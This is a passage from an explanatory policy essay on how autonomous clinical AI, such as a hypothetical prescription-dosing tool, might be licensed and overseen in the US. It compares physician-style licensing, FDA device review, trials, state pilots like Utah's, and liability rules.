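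The threat of losing a career can deter a doctor from carelessness, but it can't deter software. Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, a board could still put an AI on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence, and a public database would list disciplined models. Supporters can argue that discipline protects patients mainly by removing dangerous practitioners, and that fines and lost sales can deter a company. The disciplinary record should attach to the company as well as the model, because the company could otherwise escape it by releasing a nearly identical model under a new name.

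A board that revoked the dosing tool's licence might also have to find care for hundreds of thousands of patients, compared with perhaps 2,000 when it suspends one doctor.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, praise the flexibility of licensing but doubt that it would be enough on its own. They expect that a central body will still have to assess a model's specific risks before anyone uses it, and they question whether boards could develop the expertise to license AI. They also think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools. On that view, a chatbot that answers any medical question would be a better reason to build a new system than the dosing tool, which existing rules may already cover.

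### How the alternatives compare

The other approaches face the same four difficulties. The entries for Gottlieb's framework are partly inferences from its scope.

| | Testing competence | Repeated errors | Updates | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Exams, then supervised cases | Narrow scope and monitoring | Needs a rule for retesting | Moves towards the developer as autonomy grows |
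| Device review | Evidence for a stated use | Injury reports and recalls | New submission or change plan | Mainly the maker |
| Clinical trial | Comparison of patients' outcomes | Finds common harms but misses rare ones | Result applies to the version tested | Sponsor and investigators |
| State test programme | Benchmarks in a contract | Few patients at first | Whatever the contract requires | Set partly by the contract |
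| Gottlieb's framework | Depends on what Congress enacts | Confined to the centres using the model | The centre controls its own | Mainly the centre |

Device review has legal force and experienced staff, which a new licensing office would take years to acquire. Its weakness is that most AI devices have gone through the 510(k) route, which often doesn't require clinical trials, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026). Some companies also avoid medical claims to keep their products outside FDA's authority. Companies could avoid a licensing law in the same way if it covered only products sold as clinicians.

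A randomised trial gives better evidence of whether patients benefit than the other approaches do. Independent monitors can stop a trial early, and participants know they are in an experiment. But by the end of a two-year trial, the company may no longer sell the model that was tested. Trials are therefore better suited to the largest steps, such as letting the AI act without a doctor's approval, than to checking every retrained version.

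State test programmes can start quickly, but Freyer and colleagues note that such programmes need too many resources to work on a large scale. Utah has about 40 proposals waiting and may be close to the limit of what its programme can handle. Bressman told Penn LDI that states should set clear standards themselves rather than let developers set the terms.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate law for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He argues that Congress should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He had earlier warned in AEI's *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine* that FDA's approach could keep advanced tools out of electronic medical records.

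There is a good case for treating these centres differently, because a hospital that builds its own model decides when to update it, can see what happens to the patients, and can't blame an outside vendor. But according to Stanford Medicine (2025), Robert Califf, another former commissioner, has warned that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. If that is true of the leading hospitals, Gottlieb's framework would need outside checks. The framework also does little for a rural clinic that has to buy its AI.

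### The four models Utah put to its medical board

In 2026, Utah officials asked the state's medical board to help evaluate four "long-term regulatory hypotheses", which the State of Utah's slides describe briefly:

- Collaborative practice, in which AI works with a physician who oversees it
- Physician licensure, with training that FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the state's licensing division
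- A clinical trial framework, in which structured and monitored trials supply the evidence
- AI lifecycle management, which covers a model from start to finish and includes checks for harm, drift and bias

These approaches can be combined. The dosing tool could begin under a physician's oversight, go through a trial before losing that oversight, and be monitored for drift afterwards. The main choice is whether and how a physician's oversight ends. Under collaborative practice it never does, which keeps a doctor responsible but saves less of doctors' time. Licensure would let the tool work without that oversight, but Utah's version requires the FDA to evaluate the AI's training, and the FDA has not agreed to do so.

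### Whether FDA or the states have authority

FDA regulates medical products, and states license the people who practise medicine. Federal law also generally bars FDA from interfering with a doctor's decision to use a legally sold device on a patient. An AI that renews prescriptions falls on both sides of this division, because it is a product that does a practitioner's work.

Utah argues that states regulate prescribing because it is part of the practice of medicine, according to Penn LDI. That is right about prescribing, but the software may still be a medical device. Software that gives patients treatment advice normally is one, and a state can waive only its own laws. Utah and FDA could therefore both have authority over Doctronic's system.

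The Associated Press reported that FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. This is a decision about enforcement and doesn't settle what the law requires. A later commissioner could reverse that decision, and companies that had built a business on it would then have to get clearance or stop.

Federal drug law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed to prescribe, but Utah has waived its rules for the AI without licensing it. The pilot partly avoids this problem by naming a clinician as the prescriber.

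The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe without a person's approval. The AI would count as a practitioner if the state had authorised it and FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill is some evidence that existing law doesn't clearly allow this, although legislators sometimes write bills only to remove doubt. Requiring both permissions seems sensible, but the bill itself doesn't require an exam or a supervised period.

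Some groups want states to act without FDA. ALEC, which drafts model bills for state legislators, has one called the *Clinical AI Services Act* that would make AI a new type of healthcare provider and distinguish its services from medical devices. A similar bill, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would separate informational from autonomous systems and preventive from critical conditions. Neither bill could bind FDA, because a state can't change the federal definition of a device by calling the software a provider.

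The Cicero bill also declares that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Professional boards have protected those interests before. In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Doctors on a board that licensed AI would be ruling on a competitor. But they would also know the most about how patients get hurt, so adding members from outside the profession would be better than excluding doctors.

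AI companies are lobbying for a single national licence, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. Bergman also wants a federal certificate of competence, but would leave supervision, scope of practice and enforcement to the states. This is probably the best division. A model reads a kidney test equally well in Utah and Ohio, so there is little gain in all 50 states examining it, but states differ in how many doctors could take over if it failed. But a mistake by the federal office would affect every state at once, which is a reason to keep the first licences narrow.

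### Who is liable for an error

Health systems, insurers and developers discussed autonomous prescribing for high blood pressure at a November 2025 workshop. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) lists uncertainty about liability as one barrier to removing people from the process. A US patient can generally sue a doctor for malpractice, a clinic for its own or its staff's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so the middle column below is only a rough guide.

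| Stage | Likely defendants now | Bressman and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every dose | Mainly the doctor and clinic | Supervising clinician and institution |
| Doctors review doses afterwards | Clinic and maker, and the doctor if a timely correction would have prevented harm | Depends on how restricted the licence is |
| The tool acts alone | Mainly the maker, and the clinic if it ignored warnings | Developer, especially for lower-risk tasks |

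Moving liability to the developer as autonomy grows makes sense, because the developer gains control as the doctor loses it. But the proposal also leaves the clinician and institution liable for higher-risk functions. The developer would then pay least when its product was least proven or most dangerous. It would also have a reason to keep a doctor as a nominal supervisor, approving 200 doses with one click, even though this would protect the company more than the patients.

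The AMA objects to using doctors this way. It argues that they shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when they have little control over how others build and deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA wants separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Its framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses determine who pays when a patient sues. If a clinic has agreed to cover the dosing company's losses, the company has little financial reason to fix a fault that only it can fix.

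A fairer rule would charge each party for the failures it could have prevented. The company would pay if the model misread a kidney test, the clinic if it kept using faulty blood pressure cuffs after a warning, and the doctor if they approved a dose that the patient's record plainly ruled out. All three could contribute to one injury, and the patient shouldn't have to work out each party's share of the blame before getting any money. A court could make the company pay the patient first, then let it recover part of the sum from the others.

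The route to market also affects whom a patient can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. Under a 1996 ruling, claims over devices with 510(k) clearance can usually go ahead. If FDA required premarket approval for the dosing tool because the tool acted alone, patients could lose their strongest claim against the company just as doctors stopped approving the doses. Congress would have to decide whether a federal AI licence had the same effect.
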